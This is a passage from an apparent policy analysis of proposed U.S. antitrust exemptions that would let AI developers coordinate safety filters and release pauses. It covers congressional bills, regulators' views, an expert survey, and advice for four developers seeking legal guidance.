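The Banks–Schiff bill's fate depends on the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption for the House version in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. One person told Bloomberg in September that the Banks–Schiff bill was part of the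 defence bill. On December 4, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that leaders were close to releasing the final text. Developers cannot count on the exemption until that text is released.

Even an enacted exemption can expire. The senators modelled their proposal on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed 20 months after the agencies' policy statement because companies were still nervous. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Act will lapse on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035.

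### Whether AI needs a wider exemption

Felstead's 2025 paper proposes amending the research statute to cover pauses too. Companies would have to show a clear link between the pause and a specific risk, and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Felstead also supports an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, and new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

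Officials from both parties have been unenthusiastic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the law does not forbid legitimate safety collaboration. Woodward also thinks existing law is flexible enough. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

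Kanter's claim that companies need not coordinate is more convincing for filters than for delays. His other claim is right about most safety work, but if that work is plainly lawful, the agencies would lose little by saying so in writing. Kanter and Khan were in office when the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines without a replacement. Ferguson, now the leading sceptic of an exemption, voted against the withdrawal.

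The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust experts on whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. The most common answer was that companies don't need an exemption but would benefit from guidance, including quick replies to business review requests. Almost nobody wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One contributor feared that Congress would pass rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could do the job under current law, and a third preferred direct regulation of AI.

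Companies cannot safely rely for long on guidance that agencies can easily withdraw, as they learned in 2024. The survey asked about slowing down, where guidance helps least because a private plaintiff can still ask a court to apply the per se rule, whatever the agencies have written. As Mondaq points out, an agency cannot create an exemption by issuing a statement. Experts who want guidance but no exemption are therefore accepting, in practice, that developers will not sign binding agreements to slow down unless a law requires them to. Their position is reasonable because legislators can set the terms of a pause better than the companies can, but it leaves the companies without a lawful way to agree on one in the meantime.

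### What the four developers should ask

The developers should ask about the release ban separately from the shared prompts and filter, because an authority that objects to the ban may refuse to comment on a package that contains it. In the United States, they could request a business review of the prompts and filter, and notify the filter project under the research statute. In Europe, they probably don't need a guidance letter for the prompts. If they want one for the filter, they should describe who can join, who sees which data, and whether each company may use a different filter.

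The companies should request approval only for the trial year, with published test results and no release ban, rather than for the ban as it stands. They have little evidence yet that the ban meets the European conditions, and an American official who believes that the per se rule applies has no reason to consider any evidence. The trial could show whether they need anything stricter.

If the Banks–Schiff bill becomes law, the developers could rewrite the ban to cover only the listed dangers and send the notice. Article 101 would still apply in the EU. Limiting the ban to American releases would reduce the legal risk there, but the developers could then sell the failed model in Europe, and an attacker in Ohio could probably still use it.
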